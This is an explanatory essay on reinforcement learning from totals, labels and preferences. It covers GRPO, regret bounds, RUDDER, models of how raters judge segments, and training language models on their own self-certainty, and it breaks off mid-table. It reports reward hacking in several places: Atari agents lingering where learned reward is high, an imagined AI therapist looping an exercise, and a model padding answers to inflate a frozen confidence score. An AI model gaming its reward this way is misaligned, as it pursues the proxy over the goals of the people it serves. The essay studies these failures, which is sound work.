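GRPO has no critic, so it uses the group's mean score to estimate $V_\pi$ for the question, which is the average score the current policy would get. It makes a new estimate for every group, so the estimate doesn't go out of date. Because the mean includes the score of the answer being judged, it shrinks the average gradient slightly without changing its direction. For a group of eight, the reduction is one eighth before the division by the standard deviation.

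*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than methods with a critic. The agent must also be able to restart from the same situation many times, which is easy for a language model but much harder for a robot in a busy warehouse.

GRPO also gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the correct answer, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The effect should average out over many answers, since those with the mistake will fail more often, but this is the same slow averaging as in the 100 picks.

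### How much can an agent learn from totals?

Theorists measure how well an agent learns from sparse feedback by its regret, the total shortfall in expected score compared with always using the best policy. If regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, the average shortfall per run goes to zero, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, each depending only on the state and action. After a run, the agent sees the noisy total and the list of states and actions, but none of the step rewards. It estimates the step rewards by least squares, choosing the values whose totals come closest to the scores it has seen. Suppose the agent uses a corridor twice and a staircase once in one run and scores 0.4, then uses the corridor once and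 the staircase twice in another and scores 0.5. Without noise, the corridor must be worth 0.1 and the staircase 0.2. If every possible run used both equally often, the agent could learn only the sum of their rewards, but it wouldn't need to know more than that to choose a policy.

Their bounds all grow with the square root of the number of runs, but they differ in how they depend on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and the length of a run $H$. A bound says nothing until it falls below $H$ per run, which is the most an agent can lose. For 10 states, 4 actions and runs of 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this happens after the following numbers of runs:

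| What the agent knows and can compute | Regret after $K$ runs | Runs before the bound says anything |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions known, unlimited computation | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ | 1,600 |
| Transitions known, practical algorithm | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ | 64,000 |
| Transitions unknown, practical algorithm | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ | 12.8 million |

These are upper limits, so an agent may do much better. They show that an agent can learn from totals without needing a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of each run.

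REINFORCE has no such guarantee. Efroni and colleagues point out that it can need exponentially many runs when exploration is hard. For example, if a robot scores only after making the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, a random policy succeeds about once in a million runs. Until the first success, every score is 0, so every gradient estimate is 0 too. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would solve this but do not prove it.

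### Thumbs up or thumbs down

A person may be able to judge only whether a run was good. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives a single label, 1 or 0, after each run. They don't assume any step rewards. They assume instead that the agent knows a list of numerical features of each trajectory, and that the probability of a 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of these features:

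$$P(1 \mid \tau) = \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$$

The agent knows the features $\phi(\tau)$ and an upper limit $B$ on the size of the weights $w$, but it has to learn the weights. It aims to get as many 1s as possible.

The best policy may need memory even if $z$ is a plain sum over steps. Suppose an agent has one choice left. It can play safe, which leaves $z$ unchanged, or gamble, which raises or lowers $z$ by 2 with equal probability. If $z$ is −2, playing safe succeeds with probability 0.12 and gambling with probability 0.26. If $z$ is +2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.74. The agent should gamble only when it is behind, so it has to remember the running total of $z$.

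Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret again grows with the square root of the number of runs, even if the agent has to learn the transitions. The bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with $B$. The algorithm searches through policies that depend on the whole past, which may be impractical. They also give a faster algorithm for when the features are sums over steps and the agent can explore them thoroughly, but its regret grows more quickly.

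More frequent feedback might help, and Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out by how much in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide each trajectory into $m$ equal segments and give the agent feedback after each one. The benefit of using more segments depends on the kind of feedback.

With binary labels, dividing each run into more segments greatly lowers the regret bound. The bound contains the factor $e^{Hr/2m}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $r$ is the largest possible step reward, and $m$ is the number of segments, each with one label. A lower bound shows that nearly this factor is unavoidable in some problems. For runs of 100 steps and $r = 0.5$, the factor is about 72 billion with one label per run and 12 with ten.

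The logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. Suppose a good run has a total reward of 20 and a slightly worse one has 18. The chance of a thumbs down is 2 in a billion for the first and 15 in a billion for the second, so the agent will practically never see a difference. If we instead split each run into ten segments of equal reward and label each segment, the chance of a thumbs down per segment is 11.9% for the good run and 14.2% for the worse one, and a few thousand labels are enough to tell them apart.

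When the agent sees the sum of rewards in each segment, dividing the trajectory into more segments hardly reduces regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither the upper nor the lower bound depends on the number of segments, $m$. Ten partial sums give the agent more observations than one total, but each covers only a tenth of the trajectory, and the agent needs to know how good whole trajectories are. In simulations with 100-step trajectories, using more segments sharply reduced regret under binary labels but barely changed it under sums.

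The exponential number of binary labels needed depends on how people are assumed to rate. If raters give a thumbs up to any run with a positive total reward, they will approve of nearly everything once the agent is competent. If they instead approve only of runs that are better than usual, the chance of a thumbs up remains sensitive to the total reward, and a single label per run is much more informative. But their standard then changes as the policy improves, so the same trajectory can get a different label later in training.

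Unlike Chatterji and colleagues, Du and colleagues have their agent maximise the hidden total reward, using the labels only as evidence about it. The agent therefore doesn't need to gamble when its reward so far is low, and the best policy needs no memory of earlier steps.

Grades are a compromise between labels and sums of rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) let a rater choose one of several levels after each trajectory. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the features of each trajectory, and that each level has its own unknown weights on those features. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, and exponentially with the limit on the size of the weights.

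The proof as written requires a certain matrix to be invertible, but it never is, because adding the same numbers to every level's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Setting one level's weights to zero should fix this gap. The experiments used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem, with REINFORCE, memoryless policies and a hand-chosen exploration bonus. It learned to collect coins and reach a goal in a small grid, but learned more slowly when some of the grades were random.

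### Turning one score into many rewards

Another approach turns the final score into step rewards and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a recurrent network on completed runs to predict the final return. The agent's new reward at each step is the change in that prediction, much as in the earlier split that used a reference policy's forecasts. The agent can then receive the reward for a key action immediately, even if the original reward comes hundreds of steps later.

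The changes in the prediction add up to the last prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the true return, so each run's total reward stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies also stay the same, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

Good predictions make learning faster. In the ideal case, each reward is on average the difference between consecutive $Q$ values, and the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward. But $Q$ belongs to a particular policy, so the ideal rewards do too. In the choice between left and right, with $q$ as the probability of picking the good branch, they are:

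| Run | Score | Rewards if $q = 0.2$ | Rewards if $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good branch | 10 | 2, then 8 | 9, then 1 |
| Left, bad branch | 0 | 2, then −2 | 9, then −9 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent improves from 0.2 to 0.9 but keeps the old rewards, going left still earns an immediate reward of 2 and going right earns 4. An agent that looks only at the immediate reward will wrongly go right, but one that adds up the rewards over the whole run will find that left is worth 9 on average.

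Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that their predictor isn't a value function because it receives the whole sequence. That is true of its last prediction. But *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that the training also penalises errors in the predictions from unfinished runs. Those predictions are forecasts that depend on the policies used to produce the training data.

On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned far faster than standard methods. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a strong baseline on 32 and ended with a higher average score on 29, which isn't far from an even split. The gains were clearest on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, has trouble with very long sequences, and can create spurious rewards through prediction errors.

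Later methods often fit the step rewards directly, by finding a function of state and action whose sum over each run is as close as possible to the return. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) reduces the computation this takes for long runs by using random parts of each run. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method that spreads the return evenly over all steps, much as GRPO does with tokens.

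Fitting rewards this way assumes that the return is at least approximately a sum of step rewards, as *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. The earlier two-picks score, which is 1 if the picks differ and 0 if they match, violates this assumption. If all four runs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives every run a total of 0.5, so every policy gets the same total and the agent learns nothing. RUDDER avoids this because its predictor remembers the first pick.

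*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The state is the text so far, and adding a given segment always produces the same next state. All the uncertainty about the final score therefore comes from what the model will write next, so the value of a half-finished answer depends only on the policy and the scoring rule.

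One could estimate that value by letting the model finish each partial answer many times, but this is too slow for training. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead measure how much each segment raises the probability the model gives a reference answer and a reference solution. This needs no extra generation and no second network, but someone has to supply the solution. The estimate is also too low whenever other solutions would work. If the reference uses algebra and the model starts a valid geometric proof, a useful segment could lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues assume such cases are rare, partly because mathematics problems usually have a unique answer, but a problem with one answer can have many solutions.

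### What the score does and what the value function does

The score determines which policy is best, and an agent using REINFORCE can improve its policy from that score alone. Value estimates from a critic, a group of answers or a return predictor make this practical. In the example with 100 picks, an agent given exact values learned as much from one run as an agent given only the score learned from about 10,000.

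## What goes wrong when a value estimate is mistaken for the score?

Developers often ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour rather than rate whole runs. A rater watches clips of two segments (stretches of consecutive states and actions from a trajectory) and picks the better one. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that would explain many such choices, and the agent trains on the learned rewards.

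A segment usually stops before the run is over, so the rater may judge it partly by what is likely to happen next. An algorithm that treats this forecast as a reward will reward the agent for reaching promising situations, even if they don't lead to good outcomes.

### Partial return and regret

Most of this work assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The probability that a rater prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ is then

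$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mu\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the logistic function. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first is higher by 1, it is 73%. The algorithm adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a segment departs from optimal behaviour. They call this departure regret. If each action always has the same result, the regret of a segment with $L$ steps is

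$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big]$$

The first term is the most the agent could have expected to earn from the start of the segment. The bracket contains what it earned during the segment plus the most it can still expect to earn afterwards. Regret is 0 if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. In this model, the probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ is $\mu(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))$.

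Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In segment A, the car speeds towards the wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In segment B, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

| Segment | Value at the start | Reward inside | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heading for a crash | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 |
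| B, escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A, because nothing bad has happened yet. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will choose B. If raters choose B, an algorithm that assumes partial return has to fit their choices with rewards inside the segments, for instance a positive reward for steering away from a wall.

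This problem can disappear with complete runs. If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance, their starting values are equal and their final values are 0, so the two models make the same prediction. The value estimate matters here because the trajectory was cut short.

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the segment, where each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. This removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a segment where the ticket wins.

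### What can comparisons reveal about the reward?

Suppose an agent can play safe for 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling is the better choice, but playing safe would be better if the prize were 9. Raters who always choose the segment with the higher partial return would rank a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss in both cases, so their comparisons can't show which action is better. Raters who judge by regret would rank both the win and the loss above playing safe if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9.

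Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. They also prove that comparisons based on partial return can fail to do so, even when the raters' choices are noisy. If both segments in every pair have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, so the predicted choices stay the same even though the best policy can change. For example, a robot that gets −1 per step in a maze should leave as soon as possible, but if 2 is added to every reward, it should stay forever.

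Single-step segments have a further problem, because their partial return doesn't depend on the discount factor. Comparing them therefore gives no information about how much later rewards should count, even though that weighting can determine which policy is best.

These proofs concern what ideal raters would reveal. To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare segments in which a van crossed a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for ordinary moves, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants first learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

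They measured each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

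Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to choose the one in which the van's prospects had improved more, which is more direct evidence that forecasts mattered.

The choice of model made less difference to the final policy. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

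### When the learned reward is an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why assuming partial return works as well as it does if people judge by regret. The algorithm fits a number to each step so that the sums over segments predict people's choices. Under the regret model, that number is the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, so the algorithm learns an advantage function and passes it to the agent as a reward function.

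This does no harm if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The advantages along a trajectory therefore add up to at most 0, and they reach 0 only if the agent acts optimally throughout. In the earlier choice between left and right, the scores were 10 for the good branch, 4 for going right and 0 for the bad branch. The sums of the optimal advantages are 0, −6 and −10, which are the same scores lowered by 10.

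Using the exact advantage as the reward makes learning easier, because the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. But training is unnecessary, since the agent could just choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.

A learned advantage is approximate, so its highest value in a state may not be 0. Suppose a robot in a maze has a true reward of −1 per step. A step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because it wastes two steps. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, they are +1.5 and −0.5. When these are used as rewards, the robot can repeatedly step away and back for a total of +1 each time, so it never leaves. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal the mistake. If the values are too low instead, the agent will try to end every run, even when it should continue.

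Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage avoids this bias, because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change which action is highest. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 training runs on small grids with simulated raters. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted which use would do better, based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. In the other two, both uses did nearly as well as possible.

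One recommended fix is to include segments that continue after the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the algorithm a fixed point of comparison and brings the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, although not all the way.

For chatbots, the mistake often has no effect on behaviour. Developers typically compare single replies and train the model to maximise the learned score of each reply, ignoring later turns, so the reply with the highest reward also has the highest advantage. Adding up the scores over a conversation would be riskier, because scores that are too high could encourage the model to prolong the conversation.

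### Raters with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, but developers may want an agent to do things that people can't do well themselves. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore replace the optimal value with whatever future the rater expects. They assume that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

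$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V(s_L)$$

Here $V$ represents the rater's own beliefs about what will follow, which may be wrong. In the car example, segment A has a bootstrapped return of −50 and segment B has −1, so this model also predicts that people will choose B.

A score that leaves out the value of the starting state can rank trajectories differently from the regret model. Suppose one maze robot starts ten steps from the exit and steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and steps in the wrong direction. Each step has a reward of -1.

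| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 steps away to 9 | −1 | 0 | −1 − 9 = −10 |
| From 3 steps away to 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 − 4 = −5 |

The two robots have the same partial return, but a rater who judges decisions will choose the first, and a rater who judges prospects will choose the second.

Keeping a rater's beliefs separate from the reward matters when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure, and mistakenly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The rater may choose a segment that heads left. If the agent interprets that choice as if the rater knew how the grid really works, it will infer a reward on the left. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken $V$ and leave the reward at the treasure.

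The model can separate reward from forecast because a reward counts wherever it occurs in the segment, while the forecast counts only at the end. If two segments end in the same state, their forecasts cancel, so only the rewards can explain the rater's choice. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the model recovers the rater's goals under two conditions. A reward function must be able to represent those goals, and the rater must compare segments by imagining one consistent way for the future to unfold. In that future, the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

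They also work out what happens when an algorithm assumes one model and people follow another. The table shows whether the learned reward represents the rater's goals, given unlimited comparisons and an agent that knows the environment:

| How people judge | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
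| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

In this table, assuming that raters judge by bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives, but it may require a lot of data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the algorithm recovered the same goal from two raters with different beliefs about the walls. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. The raters were programs that followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the simulation doesn't show that people judge this way.

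### Changing how people judge

A developer can try to influence people to form preferences the way a model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits them better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They left the game's rewards unchanged and influenced only how participants used those rewards to compare segments.

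In the first experiment, some participants saw the partial return of each segment, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Seeing either number moved participants' choices towards the corresponding model, although nobody told them to use it. Developers can't normally show people these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function the developers are trying to learn.

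The second experiment taught each group of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities. Both groups' comparisons again moved towards the model they had learned. Training in regret also improved the learned reward functions. Training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so people can follow a model more closely and still provide less useful comparisons.

When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, only the training in partial return carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game was too tiring, and participants trained in regret did report more difficulty concentrating. Rewording the question alone had significant effects in only some settings. Regret may be the more informative standard, but it is harder to teach.

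### Forecasting the policy on the screen

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume instead that raters forecast returns under $\pi$, the policy that produced the segment. A rater who has watched a clumsy robot may expect it to remain clumsy. In their model, people judge a segment by the discounted rewards before its last step plus an estimate of $Q_\pi$ for that step. A rater can then judge the same segment differently if they know that a better policy will take over.

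This would be a serious problem if SP3O learned a permanent reward function, but it uses the comparisons to improve the policy directly and collects new ones after a limited number of updates. If 73% of raters prefer one segment, the algorithm infers that its return is about 1 higher and makes its actions more likely. Assmus and colleagues prove that this gives the correct direction of improvement for the whole task if the forecasts are accurate and the policy is still the one that produced the segments. The forecasts serve the same purpose as a critic, and the algorithm replaces them before they are far out of date.

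The best segment length depends on how good the forecasts are. If the forecast for the last step can be wrong by up to $\nu$, the bound on the error in estimating the policy's value contains the term $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$, where $L$ is the segment length. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this term is $\nu$ for one-step segments and about $0.14\nu$ for 20-step segments. But if raters watch the same total number of steps, longer segments mean fewer comparisons, and so more random error.

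In simulated robot tasks, SP3O did better on the longest runs than three other methods that also had no reward model, provided its segments were a suitable length. But the raters were simulated, and their "forecast" was the discounted reward that the robot actually collected in the rest of the run, which a person who saw only the segment wouldn't know. In a test on making a language model less toxic, a program compared individual sentences. SP3O did about as well as the best alternative on short texts and learned faster on longer ones. Neither test shows how well the method would work with human raters, who would have to keep answering questions throughout training.

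### Means mistaken for ends

Although treating an exact advantage as a reward is harmless, treating a value as a reward can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an environment with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a means to an end with reward −1, and the end itself with a large reward $M$.

The agent can stay or move. Moving from the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Moving from the means leads straight to the end, but the agent can also stay at the means indefinitely. After reaching the end, it always returns to the waiting state. The aim is to maximize average reward per step.

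When $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average, receives a reward of $-1$ at the means and receives $100$ at the end. Its total reward is 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

An agent at the means has finished waiting, so its prospects are excellent. Measured from the waiting state, the optimal value of the means is 97.1 and that of the end is 99.0, although their rewards are −1 and 100. Now suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% optimal value:

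| State | True reward | Optimal value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The learned reward looks almost right, and the end still has by far the highest reward. But an agent that always moves averages 1.0 per step in learned reward, while one that stops at the means gets 1.9 at every step. An agent that maximizes learned reward therefore stays at the means forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest of any policy.

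In this example, mixing in just over 2% of the value causes the failure. The threshold is roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$, so with $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ it is about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the proportion of value in the mixture, some environments of this form are extreme enough to produce the worst result.

Two properties make the environment so sensitive. The agent has to wait a long time between visits to the high-reward state, and it can stay as long as it wants in another state that has a high value but a low reward. Even a small bonus collected there at every step adds up to more than a large reward collected once in 102 steps.

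The value of 97.1 was a forecast for an agent that moves on to the end. An agent that stays repeatedly collects part of that value without ever moving on.

The advantage doesn't have this fault, because it measures a change in prospects. Staying at the means has an advantage of −1.97, because the agent loses 1 in reward and also gives up a step that could have earned the optimal average of 0.97. Moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent trained on exact advantages would leave. Designers can use the same principle, which Andrew Ng and colleagues established in 1999, to reward progress. The designer adds reward when an estimate of value rises and subtracts the same amount when it falls, so going back and forth gains nothing.

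Comparisons can produce the harmful mixture unintentionally. Suppose raters judge by bootstrapped return, and each comparison shows two possible steps from the same state. The segments differ only in where they lead, so the raters compare the values of the two destinations. An algorithm that assumes raters judge by partial return learns these values as rewards. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state environment with $\epsilon = 0.01$, this leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. Longer segments contain more actual reward, so they produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

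Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. The learned rewards were high in both places, although the games gave no points there.

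Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward favours each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A company would probably notice this and correct it, but the corrected reward might favour some other intermediate step.

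The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The Atari cases fit the explanation, but they don't show how often it applies. The two properties suggest looking for trouble in tasks where success ends the run or is rare, and where an agent can remain almost successful indefinitely.

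## What happens when a language model is trained on its own confidence?

Comparisons between segments still require raters. A developer can instead have a language model score its own answers, without raters or an answer key, and train it on those scores. Experiments that do this test learning without external rewards in much larger systems than the agents in grid worlds and simulated playrooms.

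A model's answer is a trajectory. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole answer as one action followed by one reward, which is equivalent if only finished answers are scored. For a maths problem, a program usually scores the answer by comparing its final result with a known solution. The result is right or wrong whichever model wrote it, so the score doesn't depend on the policy. But someone has to write the solutions, and many tasks don't have any.

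### Self-certainty and Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the answer key with a measure of confidence called self-certainty. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

$$C_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Unif} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in V} \ln\big(|V|\,\pi(j \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

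where $V$ is the vocabulary, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same chance. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08.

The formula uses all the probabilities at each position, regardless of which token the model picked there. A surprising word therefore doesn't lower the score by itself. It can affect the score only by making the text that follows easier or harder to predict.

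The training method, Intuitor, keeps GRPO and changes only the score. The model writes several answers to each problem, seven in the main experiments, and a program computes the self-certainty of each answer. GRPO then normalises these scores within the group and updates the model.

Three answers with self-certainties of 14, 15 and 19 get advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. If all three are wrong, training still makes the third more likely. Scoring against an answer key would give all three a 0, and GRPO would get no training signal from the group. Confidence can therefore provide a signal on problems where verification can't, but that signal isn't guaranteed to favor correct answers.

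Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from a mathematics dataset called MATH. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Score used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
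|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Verified answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor did nearly as well as training on verified answers, trailing by 12 of the 500 questions on MATH500, though it used no solutions. It also learned faster at first, reaching 61.8% after ten updates, compared with 59.6% for verified answers. As a control, the researchers gave each answer a random score of 0 or 1, and the model got much worse, so updating the model isn't enough to produce the gains.

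The results on code are more surprising because the model was trained only on mathematics. Part of the explanation is that the model started to attempt the task. In one example, the model trained on verified answers returned the code placeholder unchanged, while Intuitor's model planned a solution in words and then wrote a program.

This advantage depends on the training settings and the model, though. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, Intuitor scored 8.1% to 9.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the untrained model. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 19.0%, against 20.0% for training on verified answers, and on the 14B version it scored 30.0% against 29.6%. The mathematics results are more consistent. On MATH500, Intuitor equalled or slightly beat training on verified answers with both larger models, and came within two percentage points of it with Llama and OLMo models.

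### The same answer can score higher without getting better

The network that Intuitor trains also computes the score. Suppose a model with the four-token vocabulary initially gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7 at every position, and training raises this to 0.97. The self-certainty of a given answer rises from 0.43 to 2.08, even though the answer is unchanged and no more correct than before. Self-certainty is therefore policy-dependent, like the occupancy score, but it rewards concentrated probabilities instead of unlikely actions.

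Normalising within the group removes part of this effect. If every answer to a question gains 2 points, the advantages stay the same. The model can't improve its advantages by becoming more confident about everything, so the effect of training depends on whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong answers to the same question. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this within-question discrimination in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. They describe evidence that a model can be well calibrated overall, with confidence that matches its average accuracy, and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on a single question.

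On MATH500, right answers had higher self-certainty than wrong ones after both kinds of training. Intuitor separated them best, and it also produced higher self-certainty overall. So a model can become overconfident while its confidence is still useful for ranking answers.

The second gradient term comes from the score's dependence on the policy. It is zero for the occupancy score but usually not for self-certainty, because the network can raise the self-certainty of existing text by sharpening its predictions. Intuitor leaves the term out by treating the scores as fixed during each update. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the network to raise self-certainty directly. Accuracy improved at first, and then the model collapsed.

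### A frozen copy as the judge

If a frozen copy of the starting model computes self-certainty, each answer keeps the same score throughout training. Self-certainty is then an ordinary trajectory score.

In the experiment, after about 100 updates, the model learned to answer the question and then append another problem that it had already solved. The appended text was easy to predict, so it raised the response's average score per token. For example, if 300 tokens answering the question average 15 and 300 tokens of a solved problem average 25, the whole response scores 20. Responses suddenly grew longer and accuracy collapsed, but neither happened when the scorer was updated along with the model.

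Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. This may be because the model also becomes more confident about the real work, so padding raises the average less. With a frozen scorer, padding keeps its full advantage.

The conclusion is too strong, because the paper's larger models show a similar problem with a scorer that updates during training. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and Intuitor made this worse. Training became stable only after the researchers simplified the instructions, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers per problem. The instructions for the 3B model had also told it to stop as soon as it had given its final answer. The comparison does show that freezing a scorer isn't enough to make it a good one, because its weaknesses stay the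 same and the policy can learn to exploit them throughout training.

### Early gains and later decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed several models for longer and compared three scores. One was self-certainty. Another was the negative of the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is highest when the model is sure of every token. The third was the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. Like Zhao and colleagues, they trained on the 7,500 MATH problems with GRPO. With self-certainty, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows:

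| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
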